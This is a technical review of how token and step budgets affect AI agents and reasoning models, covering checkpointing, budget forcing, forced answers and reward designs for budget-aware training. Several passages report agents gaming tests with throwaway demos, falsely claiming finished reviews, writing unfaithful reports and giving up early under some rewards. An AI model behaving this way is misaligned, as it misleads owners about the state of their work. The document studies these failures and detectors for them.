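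The theory applies to agents only loosely. It assumes that more time doesn't make the result worse, but an agent's next edit can break code that worked. Anthropic found that even in a loop where one agent critiqued another's web designs, a middle version was regularly better than the last. Keeping every version partly solves this if someone can tell which is best. A performance profile is also an average over many runs, but token use varies so much between runs of the same task that the average is a poor guide to any single run.

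### Leaving something usable

An agent can make its work interruptible by saving a working version after each subgoal. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), an account of a talk by Anthropic's Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson, gives the procedure step by step. The opening session turns the request into a list of features and sets up version control, a progress file and a script that starts the application. Each later session then does the following:

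1. Read the progress file, start the application and confirm that it works.
2. Choose one feature whose tests don't yet pass.
3. Build the feature and try it out in a browser.
4. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.

If a cap ends the run in the middle of a feature, the last saved version still works, and the owner loses only the work since that save.

The feature list is meant to stop a later session from seeing a half-built site and declaring it done. For the copy of its chat website, Anthropic had the first session list more than 200 features, such as starting a new conversation, and mark them all as failing. Later sessions could then see what remained instead of guessing from the look of the site. The list was stored in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

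The evidence for these methods comes from Anthropic's experience, and no controlled comparison shows how much each one helps. Wilson said that a list of hundreds of features could also commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions. Newer models need less of this structure, and Prabaker reported that Claude Opus 4.6 built coherently for two hours without being given features one at a time.

The reliability of a list of tested features depends on the tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), developers asked for a software library, but agents that could use the tests while working passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client, then hung when the user started it for real. Tests that run the software the way its owner will should catch more of these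 failures.

A second agent can do that testing. Anthropic gave the job to an evaluator that clicked through the running application. At first the evaluator found real bugs but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and its prompt needed several rounds of changes before its judgments were reasonable. The full harness then produced a game maker with playable games. The harness also included a planner that wrote a much fuller specification, so the evaluator wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. The run took about six hours and $200, over 20 times the cost of the single agent whose game ignored the controls. Under a fixed budget, spending on evaluation leaves less money for building.

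The agent also needs tokens for its final report. Bernstein's rule is to ask for a summary when 20% of the budget remains, but the right reserve depends on the harness. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark of chip-design tasks, checks the budget only between model calls and tool runs, so one long step can exceed the limit. The reserve must therefore cover both the report and the largest step that could come before the next check. If the budget counts text each time the model reads it, the reserve must also cover one more reading of the conversation, which is already 35,000 tokens at turn 31 in Kumar and Pandey's simplified case.

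Nabi and colleagues reserved 512 tokens for each response. Their harness did not start a call if the call plus this reserve would exceed the cap. If a response went past the cap anyway, the harness ended the run without testing the program in the response, so it may have discarded some correct repairs. When the cap was undisclosed and the prompt had no added sentence, 253 of 544 runs ended because they exhausted the budget.

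Other harnesses submit the current state automatically. SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, has a dollar limit for each task. Nabi and colleagues note that it submits the existing edits when a run exceeds that limit. *GateTruth* similarly scores an agent's work as it stands when the agent goes over budget. Automatic submission uses no tokens and doesn't depend on the agent noticing the limit.

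No experiment here compares the same runs with and without automatic submission. The closest evidence is Budget Tracker's large gain in coding, which probably came from agents submitting their fixes in time. Automatic submission might have recovered some of those fixes without a tracker. It would help less in question answering, where the agent may have no draft to submit.

Automatic submission also has a weakness, because it will hand over a half-connected payment system as readily as a working one. A safer design would submit the last version that passed its tests and keep the later edits separately. The harness could attach a list of passing and failing features taken from its own records, so the owner gets an accurate account even if the agent never writes one. When a person or another agent will continue the work, Prabaker recommends a dated log of what the agent tried and whether it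 worked, along with a description of how the project's files are organized.

If the agent does write a report, another model can check it against the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector for this from GPT-6 Astra and their catalog of common false claims. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. A missed claim takes up the user's time later. In the cases that users challenged, sorting out the problem took a median of three more user turns and almost six minutes of recorded agent time.

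### Value that pass-or-fail scores miss

Pass-or-fail scoring can favor the agent that leaves less finished work when it reaches the limit. In the checkout example, the agent that saved after each part finished the whole job only under the 70-turn cap, while the agent that built everything at once finished under both the 60-turn and 70-turn caps. Over the four caps, the first agent's pass rate is 25% and the second's is 50%, but with partial credit they score 67% and 50%. A developer who compared harnesses by pass rate alone would remove the saving steps that give the shop a working checkout when the turns run out.

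A failing score can also mean that the agent was wrong or that it ran out of budget. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested two models on 30 problems under six combinations of step and token limits, three times each. One model, nemotron-3-ultra, failed 71 of its 540 attempts, and in 59 of those a limit stopped the run before the model gave an answer. A larger budget might have helped in those 59 runs, but it would not fix a confident wrong answer. Poor work isn't always a budget problem. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents delivered weak solutions without using up their five million tokens.

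Under the standard limits, nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 of the 30 problems on the first run and 27 on each of two reruns. Comparing only the first runs would have greatly overstated the benefit of changing the limits.

Partial credit requires a judgment about what each part is worth. If a checkout has three parts that work independently, each can earn a third of the credit. Counting features doesn't work for a database transfer, which may be worth nothing when it is two-thirds complete. It also fails when an agent's changes stop a checkout from accepting payments, because the result should score lower than the original.

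Honesty needs to be scored separately from the number of defects found. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed more of the planted defects than agents that falsely claimed to have finished. Counting defects alone would rank the agents that made false claims higher, even though owners who received an honest report knew the review was unfinished.

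## What happens when a model's reasoning is cut short or extended by force?

In the simplest case of a limit, one model answers one question without tools. A reasoning model writes its reasoning, then a special marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. The marker is a token like any other, so a program can insert it early or remove it. Researchers can therefore stop the same reasoning at many points and compare the answers.

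### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) named this technique budget forcing in *s1*. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then answers. To lengthen it, the program replaces the marker with the word "Wait" when the model tries to finish.

```
reasoning = empty
waits = 0
repeat:
    if reasoning has reached the maximum length:
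        add the end-of-thinking marker and "Final Answer:"
        return the model's answer
    token = the model's next token
    if token is the end-of-thinking marker:
        if waits < number of extensions wanted:
            discard token
            add "Wait" to reasoning
            waits = waits + 1
        else:
            add token to reasoning
            return the model's answer
    else:
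        add token to reasoning
```

Replacing a model's end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" can extend its reasoning because a language model continues whatever text it receives, including words it didn't choose. After "Wait", it is likely to recheck the previous step. In one example, a model asked to count the r's in "raspberry" counted two and tried to stop. The program replaced the marker with "Wait", and the model reread the question, counted again and answered three.

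### The s1 experiment

In January 2025, many researchers were trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a model whose accuracy rose the longer it reasoned. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to reproduce it. From 59,029 questions, they selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted, each with reasoning written by a Google model. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Only about 54% of the example solutions were correct, but the examples were meant to teach the model how to reason at length.

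The main test was AIME 2024, 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students. The original model solved 26.7%, the fine-tuned model 50.0%, and the fine-tuned model with budget forcing 56.7%. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, and budget forcing raised the number of solved problems from 15 to 17. The gain leveled off after the program had blocked six of the model's attempts to stop, and blocking too many could send the model into a loop.

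The choice of word made little difference. With two extensions, the model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word. On 198 graduate-level science questions (the GPQA Diamond benchmark), it scored 59.6% with each of the three words, compared with 57.6% without an extension. Removing the marker without adding a word lowered the score to 55.1%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared budget forcing with other ways of limiting length. They defined control as the share of test settings in which the model's token use stayed within the limits.

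| Method | Control | Best score on AIME 2024 | Accuracy as the model uses more tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget forcing | 100% | 56.7% | Rises |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | 40.0% | Falls |
| Limit on steps in the prompt | 60% | 36.7% | Rises slightly |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 36.7% | Rises |
| Drawing new answers until one is short enough | 100% | 40.0% | Falls |

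Budget forcing scores 100% because the program enforces the maximum. The results for the prompts are more informative, but each comes from only two to five settings. The model kept to a stated token limit in two of five settings, and Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that it couldn't count tokens reliably even after being trained to. When they instead limited the number of steps, at about 100 tokens per step, the model wrote a few long steps or many short ones and used about the same number of tokens either way.

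The last method in the table shows the risk of judging a cut-off by comparing answers that happened to be short with answers that happened to be long. Muennighoff and colleagues had to draw an average of 655 answers per problem to get one under 3,500 tokens, and accuracy fell as they raised the length limit. They suggest that the model gives short answers when it is on the right track from the start, and long ones when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning, but neither finding means that cutting a long attempt short would have made it right.

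### Does "Wait" really help?

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested shortening and lengthening the model's reasoning separately on AIME 2024. Lengthening gave erratic results. With a second "Wait", the s1 model got a problem wrong that it had solved with one, but solved another that it had missed. Its score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because it kept changing its answer to a single problem.

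Wu then added "Wait" twice to the answers of four other models:

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after two "Waits" | Second "Wait" left the answer unchanged | Second reply copied the first word for word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 15.6% | 87.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.9% | 82.0% | 1.1% |
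| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 55.6% |

The models often wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution. Making their output more random reduced the copying but also made most of them less accurate. These four models received "Wait" after a finished response, not in the middle of their reasoning, and two of them had no training on long reasoning, so the test may understate what budget forcing can do. But if any model's answer alternates between right and wrong, someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

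Longer extensions can reduce accuracy. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) varied the inserted phrase among "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to avoid endless repetition. One model's accuracy still fell when the number of insertions rose from six to eight, and a comparison model's accuracy fell throughout.

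Extra reasoning can also be wasted when the model chooses to write it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asked six models for answers at successive points in their reasoning, which averaged 8,281 tokens. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. When they did change it, a larger share of the changes were harmful than earlier on, and in some late stretches harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones.

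*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from "Wait" on hard math. The test used a version of the small open model Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to reason within about 4,000 tokens, and extended its reasoning with "Wait" up to four times. With as many as 64,000 tokens available, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem but solved no more problems. It gained 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. When the budget stayed at 4,000 tokens, the extensions lowered its AIME score by 36 points, presumably because answers that used to fit no longer did.

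An occasional "Wait" can catch a slip like the one in "raspberry", but these results give little reason to add it routinely.

### How good is a forced answer?

Cutting reasoning short has more predictable effects. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B several budgets and compared two ways of enforcing them. One cut the model off, so an unfinished response scored zero. The other inserted the end-of-thinking marker and the start of an answer, then allowed 16 more tokens for a multiple-choice question, 120 for a math problem and 1,024 for a program. Both methods had the same total allowance. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy with the cutoff first and with the forced answer second.

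| Reasoning budget | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.6% / 9.4% | 4.0% / 60.3% | 5.3% / 19.8% |
| 8,000 | 5.6% / 21.7% | 31.3% / 66.8% | 19.6% / 29.5% |
| 16,000 | 34.4% / 45.6% | 69.5% / 75.8% | 28.8% / 36.4% |
| 32,000 | 65.0% / 69.4% | 78.1% / 77.3% | 42.7% / 48.4% |
| 64,000 | Not available / 79.4% | 78.3% / 79.5% | 44.4% / 54.3% |

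With 4,000 tokens, the model scored 4% on GPQA Diamond, mainly because it almost never reached an answer. Forcing it to answer raised the score to 60%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the unfinished reasoning was often already good enough to pick the right one. Forcing an answer helped much less on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and an unfinished calculation rarely reveals it.

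Averages over more models show how quickly the benefit of further reasoning shrinks. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Answer forced after | Seven models, multiple choice | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 |
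| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 53.4% | Not tested |
| 500 tokens | 65.5% | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 74.2% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% | 77.0% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| Not forced | 76.9% | 90.2% (32,000-token cap) |

For the seven models, a limit of 4,000 tokens lowered average accuracy by about two points and reduced the cost to 58% of that of full reasoning. These averages overstate the accuracy of forced answers because they include answers from models that finished within the limit. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, overall accuracy was 71.7%, but it was about 56% on the questions where the limit interrupted the model. The loss also depended on the subject. At that limit, the models scored 94.1% on a set of medical exam questions, one point below their score with full reasoning, but 72.9% on GPQA Diamond, 15 points below.

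Wang and colleagues also gave the interrupted reasoning to Jev, a cheap model that chooses among options without writing anything. Given about the last 1,000 tokens of the reasoning, Jev answered 65% of the interrupted questions correctly, compared with 57% for the original models given the same text. Jev may simply be better at quick answers, since it also beat the original models by 15 points when neither had any reasoning to read. Its lead therefore may not mean that models make poor use of their own unfinished reasoning.

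Forcing a model to answer early sometimes works better than letting it run. *ThinkBit* also tested a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 27.8% with up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer. When forced to answer after 1,000 tokens, it scored 41.4%. The compressed model often failed to finish its reasoning, so much of its apparent weakness at math came from not stopping. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly found that a cap of about 30,000 tokens slightly improved scores, because it made a model stuck in a loop give its best guess.

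The budget also has to leave room for the answer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the reasoning and answer shared a 512-token cap on grade-school math problems. Accuracy was under 6% unless the grading program searched the unfinished text for a likely answer, such as the last number.

Models don't always stop reasoning when the program inserts the end-of-reasoning marker. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) recorded complete reasoning traces and then cut them at points from 10% to 90% of their length. Accuracy generally rose the later they cut. But after an early cut on a hard problem, the answer could be up to ten times as long as usual because the model continued reasoning inside it. When the program made the model start writing code immediately, the model reasoned in the code's comments. Counting only the tokens before the marker can therefore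 greatly understate how many tokens a forced answer uses.

A forced answer may also give no sign that the reasoning was incomplete. In an AIME example from Zavidnyi and colleagues, the model was still writing out its equations when it reached the limit, and it gave a final answer of 10 instead of the correct 699.

Asking a model to hurry can cause a different failure. When Wu, Miroyan and colleagues inserted a request such as "Please answer faster", GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic" and define it as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context. Accuracy fell by as much as 30% on hard problems, and panic accounted for much of the loss. When the request to hurry came 30% of the way through AIME problems, telling Qwen3-8B from the start to write compactly raised the panic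 rate from 3.8% to 13.1%.

The wording of a stop message could have a similar effect. Qwen3's standard stop phrase mentions limited time, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) also tested a cap that inserts only the marker. Without this control, researchers can't separate the effect of cutting reasoning short from the effect of mentioning time.

### Putting the limit in the prompt

A stated limit gives the model a chance to plan a shorter solution before it starts. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o-mini to add up the hours of someone's after-work activities:

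| Instruction | Tokens used | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 15 | Wrong |
| Think step by step | 258 | Right |
| Think step by step in under 50 tokens | 86 | Right |
| Think step by step in under 10 tokens | 157 | Right |

The 50-token limit cut the length by two thirds, although the model still exceeded it. With the 10-token limit, the model used nearly twice as many tokens as with the 50-token limit. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity". They found the same pattern on college-level math problems, where token use fell as they tightened the limit, then rose once the limit became unrealistic. They suggest that a model facing an impossible limit ignores it and goes back to its usual style.

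The TALE method sets a separate token limit for each question. The model first estimates how many tokens a complete answer needs, and the program puts that estimate into the prompt. Across six sets of math questions, GPT-4o-mini's average output fell from 461 to 149 tokens and its accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. Total cost fell by 59%, less than output did, because input tokens also cost money. Accuracy rose by 3 points on grade-school problems but fell by 8 on college-level ones.

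TALE's estimates work as requests to be brief, so they can be effective even when they are inaccurate. GPT-4o-mini normally explains simple arithmetic at length, so it has plenty to cut. Models that reason before answering have responded less to such requests. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy was about the same at every requested length.

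Zavidnyi and colleagues stated the token budget in the first sentence of the model's reasoning. Without that sentence, Qwen3.5-4B used an average of 27,300 tokens per AIME problem. With it, the average was 23,400, whether the stated budget was 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. Mentioning a budget seems to have shortened the reasoning slightly, regardless of the budget's size.

### Training a model to plan for a length

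Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow the number. They added "Think for N tokens" to each math problem, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If n is the number of tokens the model writes, the reward for matching an exact length is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |N − n|

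with α set to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A second version treats N as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is the same in both rules, a target of 2,000 tokens gives these rewards:

| Response | Exact length | Maximum length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
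| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

The first rule encourages the model to use all the available time even when it could finish sooner. The second gives shorter correct answers a larger reward, but gives no reward for giving up early on a problem the model can't solve.

On math problems, L1's average length was within about 3% of the target, but answers that are too long offset answers that are too short in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this problem, was about 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On other subjects, average errors were 20% to 40%. A developer who needs a guaranteed maximum would therefore still need a hard cap. The method has also been used on larger models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both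 of L1's rewards and five possible limits, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

*BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts a special token into the reasoning as a reminder after each eighth of the budget, or every 500 tokens for a budget of 4,000. Training teaches the model to use these markers, whereas most countdowns for agents give the model a number and rely on it to work out what to do. In tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the eight markers worked better than training without any. Markers every 250 tokens also worked better than markers every 50.

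A model that plans for a short length does much better than one that a program interrupts at that length. Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the model from which they had trained L1. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher on math than the interrupted model. L1 shortened its solutions partly by checking less, since words that signal self-correction were about half as frequent in its 512-token answers as in its 4,096-token ones. An interrupted model loses the rest of its reasoning, which may include the main calculation.

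The newer results from Zavidnyi and colleagues agree. On AIME, these are the approximate scores of the ordinary Qwen3.5-4B with a forced answer and of versions trained under a cap of the same size:

| Reasoning budget | Ordinary model, forced answer | Model trained under that cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 9% | 35% |
| 8,000 tokens | 22% | 50% |

The trained models had extra practice at math, so planning may not explain the whole difference. But they hadn't simply become better at math, because with 64,000 tokens they scored 25 to 30 points below the ordinary model.

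Forced answers correspond roughly to interruptible algorithms, and planned lengths to contract algorithms. If the budget is known in advance, a model that can plan for it is the better choice. Forcing an answer is still a useful backup if the reasoning runs longer than planned or a user wants the answer early.

### What doesn't carry over to agents

If a forced answer is wrong, the program can discard it and continue from the same reasoning. An agent interrupted in the same way may already have edited half the files or sent an email, and a good final message won't undo that. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues expect their findings to extend to agents, but they tested only single answers.

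The number of tokens needed to finish also varies greatly by task. Zavidnyi and colleagues could reserve 16 tokens for choosing an option and 1,024 for writing a short program. An agent halfway through replacing a payment system may need dozens of turns to reach any working state, and a harness can't get it there by inserting a marker. Budget forcing should transfer best to research agents, which can answer from the evidence they have already collected, as the Budget-Aware Value Tree does when its tool calls run out.

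When a model gives a single answer, its only budget decision is when to stop. An agent also has to divide its budget between exploring, building, testing and reporting, often before it knows how much each will need. Forcing it to reason less on each turn doesn't limit the number of turns, and could even increase total token use if a hasty decision leads to several more tool calls, because the model rereads the conversation after each one.

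"Wait" may also work differently for an agent. A model answering one question gets no new information when it continues, which helps explain why it often repeats itself. An agent can use the extra time to run a test and learn that its fix doesn't work. But it has to choose a useful action, and a general request to continue may not be enough. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, such requests hardly reduced the share of search agents that gave up.

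Developers often can't use budget forcing on the strongest models because it requires access to the reasoning as the model writes it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues couldn't run their main tests on closed models because the providers' interfaces don't let users interrupt the reasoning and insert text. A developer using such a model can set a cap or change the prompt, but only the provider can train the model to plan for a budget.

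## Does a cut-off or a penalty in training teach better budgeting?

A provider can use reinforcement learning to train an agent to manage a budget. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each whole attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes every token the model wrote in the first attempt a little more likely and every token in the other three a little less likely. Because each attempt gets a single score, the score doesn't show which step made the difference. If all four attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

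When an attempt reaches its budget, the training program can either cut it off, like a hard cap, or let it continue and subtract a penalty from its score, like a soft cost.

### Why an agent has to see the time left

Neither a cut-off nor a penalty works well if the agent can't see how much time remains. Suppose an agent in a maze can earn 20 points at a goal three steps away or 50 points at another goal seven steps away in the opposite direction. It loses a point for every step, and the run ends when it reaches a goal or runs out of steps. With five steps left, the agent should go for the 20-point goal, which nets 17 points, because heading for the other goal would lose five points and earn nothing. With ten steps left, it should go for the 50-point goal, which nets 43. With two steps left, it can't reach either goal and should stay where it is.

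The maze looks the same in all three cases, so an agent that can't see how many steps are left has to behave the same way in each. Suppose half its runs reach this spot with five steps left and half with ten. Always heading for the 50-point goal averages 19 points, and always heading for the 20-point goal averages 17. Training will therefore teach the agent to head for the 50-point goal, and half the time it will run out of steps on the way. An agent that can see how many steps are left can pick the right goal in each case and average 30.

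Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) ran a smaller version of this maze, with a limit of three steps, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent that couldn't see the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when the goal was out of reach. The agent that could see the time learned to stay put when the goal was too far away.

Part of the first agent's mistake came from its training method, which estimates the value of a position from the estimated values of its neighbors. Methods that score complete runs, as in the language-model training described here, avoid that error. But Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way still can't learn a plan that depends on the time unless it can see the time. In their simplest example, an agent earns one point for jumping and then loses a point on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, so the agent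 has to know which step that is.

Agents that see the time can also adjust how much risk they take. In one driving game, the agent was stuck in a queue nine places from an exit. Staying in line gave it a 50% chance of moving up a place, while overtaking gave it an 80% chance and a 10% risk of a crash. The agent that saw the time chose between the two based on the time left and its distance from the exit. Without that information, an agent could only learn a fixed habit for each place in the queue.

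All this assumes that the deadline is real, but trainers also cut runs short for convenience when the agent will later run for as long as it needs. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, and it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over. That is the best plan only if the run really ends there. For robots that have to keep going, they add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received after the cut-off. With this change, a robot trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

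The same distinction applies to a language-model agent. If its users will enforce a token cap, the agent should see the cap in training and plan for it. If the cap only saves compute during training, giving every truncated run a reward of zero penalizes work that might have succeeded.

### Training agents on a stated budget

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of scoring agents that work to a budget. The agent sees its total budget in the prompt and a countdown of what remains after every turn. In most versions the run can continue past zero, and the countdown then shows how far over budget the agent is.

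The agents were two small open models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps, such as ones for music and payments. There the researchers budgeted one of three resources:

| Resource | What uses it up | How an agent can save it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | Each block of code the agent sends, however many app calls it contains | Put several calls in one block |
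| API calls | Each call to an app, including looking up its documentation | Make fewer calls |
| Tokens | Everything the agent writes, including its reasoning | Think and write less |

They also used BabyAI, a grid of rooms that the agent explores through text. Each turn used one unit of the budget. The agent could make several moves in one turn, but it would not see the results in between.

Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each environment and resource, but each model had to handle six budgets. To set the AppWorld budgets, they first trained a model on task success alone and measured its spending. The smallest budget was enough for only 1% of that model's runs, and the largest was enough for 90%. For the larger model, the budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps.

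The paper reports within-budget success, which it calls budget utility, and natural compliance. Each AppWorld figure comes from four attempts at each of 168 tasks that the models hadn't trained on.

With the countdown but no further training, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. Training on task success alone improved these figures, but the trained model used about the same amount whether its budget was large or small. The better budget-dependent rewards further raised both within-budget success and compliance.

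The agents had learned to use their budgets differently. On AppWorld, three of the models trained with such rewards made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The model trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt also advised combining calls. In BabyAI, one agent planned a route that it expected to take at most five turns, which it described as "well within my 7 turn budget." It sent seven moves in one turn and finished in four turns.

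The AppWorld models kept their advantage at step budgets they hadn't trained on, on harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a different set of personal-assistant tasks. ASTRA used the same Python interface, though, so it didn't test whether the advantage carries over to a different one. The models adapted less when the budget counted API calls. They made more calls on harder tasks, but the number hardly changed with the budget, perhaps because a task needs a certain number of calls whatever the limit.

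### What each reward pays

Let R be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be its spending divided by its budget, so that c is 1 at the limit. These are the main rewards that Lamb and colleagues compared:

| Reward | Score for a run |
| --- | --- |
| Trunc | The program stops the run before any action that would exceed the budget and pays R |
| Gate | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 |
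| Gate-Neg | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ × clip(c − 1, 0, 1) |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × max(0, c − 1)) |
| Dual | R − ½ × clip(c − 1, 0, 1), minus a further p if c > 1 |

As in L1's reward, clip keeps a value between 0 and 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when x is 0. Sigmoid-Gate therefore subtracts nothing up to the limit and, beyond it, subtracts a growing amount that approaches 1.

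Dual has two penalties for going over budget. One grows with the size of the overrun, as in Linear-Mag. The other, p, is fixed regardless of the size of the overrun, and the training program adjusts it separately for each budget. It raises p if more than 5% of the runs at that budget go over and lowers it if fewer do. When 45% of runs go over, p rises by 0.024 per update for the larger model and would take about 21 updates to reach its maximum of 0.5. Because each budget has its own p, a model can't make up for exceeding tight budgets by staying within generous ones.

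Suppose an agent with a budget of 20 steps makes four attempts at a task. One succeeds in 18 steps, one succeeds in 30, one gives up after 4 and one fails after 30.

| Reward | Success in 18 steps | Success in 30 steps | Failure after 4 steps | Failure after 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | 0 (stopped at 20) |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
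| Linear-Cost | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.75 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Dual, p = 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Dual, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Training compares each score with the average of the four. Under Gate the average is 0.25, and only the 18-step success scores above it. Under Linear-Mag the average is about 0.38, so training also encourages the 30-step success, although a hard cap would have turned it into a failure. Under Gate-Neg the average is −0.25, and the quick failure scores above it, so training encourages the agent to give up early.

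### Which rewards worked best

Lamb and colleagues ranked the ten rewards by how far each fell short of the best within-budget success that any of them achieved at each budget. They averaged this shortfall over eight settings: two model sizes, each with three resources on AppWorld and one on BabyAI. The table also includes three rewards not shown above. Rate applies only a penalty for going over budget, whose size is learned. Sigmoid is a smooth penalty that begins below the limit, and Exp-Mag shrinks the reward for a success exponentially as the overrun grows.

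| Reward | Can the run pass the budget? | Does the score drop suddenly at the limit? | Does spending below the limit cost anything? | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual | Yes | Yes | No | 2.92 |
| Gate | Yes | Yes | No | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Yes | No | Yes | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Yes | No | No | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | No | Yes | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | Yes | No | No | 4.32 |
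| Gate-Neg | Yes | Yes | No | 6.00 |
| Rate | Yes | Yes | No | 7.46 |
| Trunc | No | Not applicable | No | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Yes | No | No | 14.01 |

The order at the top changes under other measures. Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest success of the ten rewards, at 20.1% of budgets, and Gate was most often within two points of the best. Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, as one would expect from how it treats the quick failure, but its agents stayed within budget partly by giving up on tasks they might have solved.

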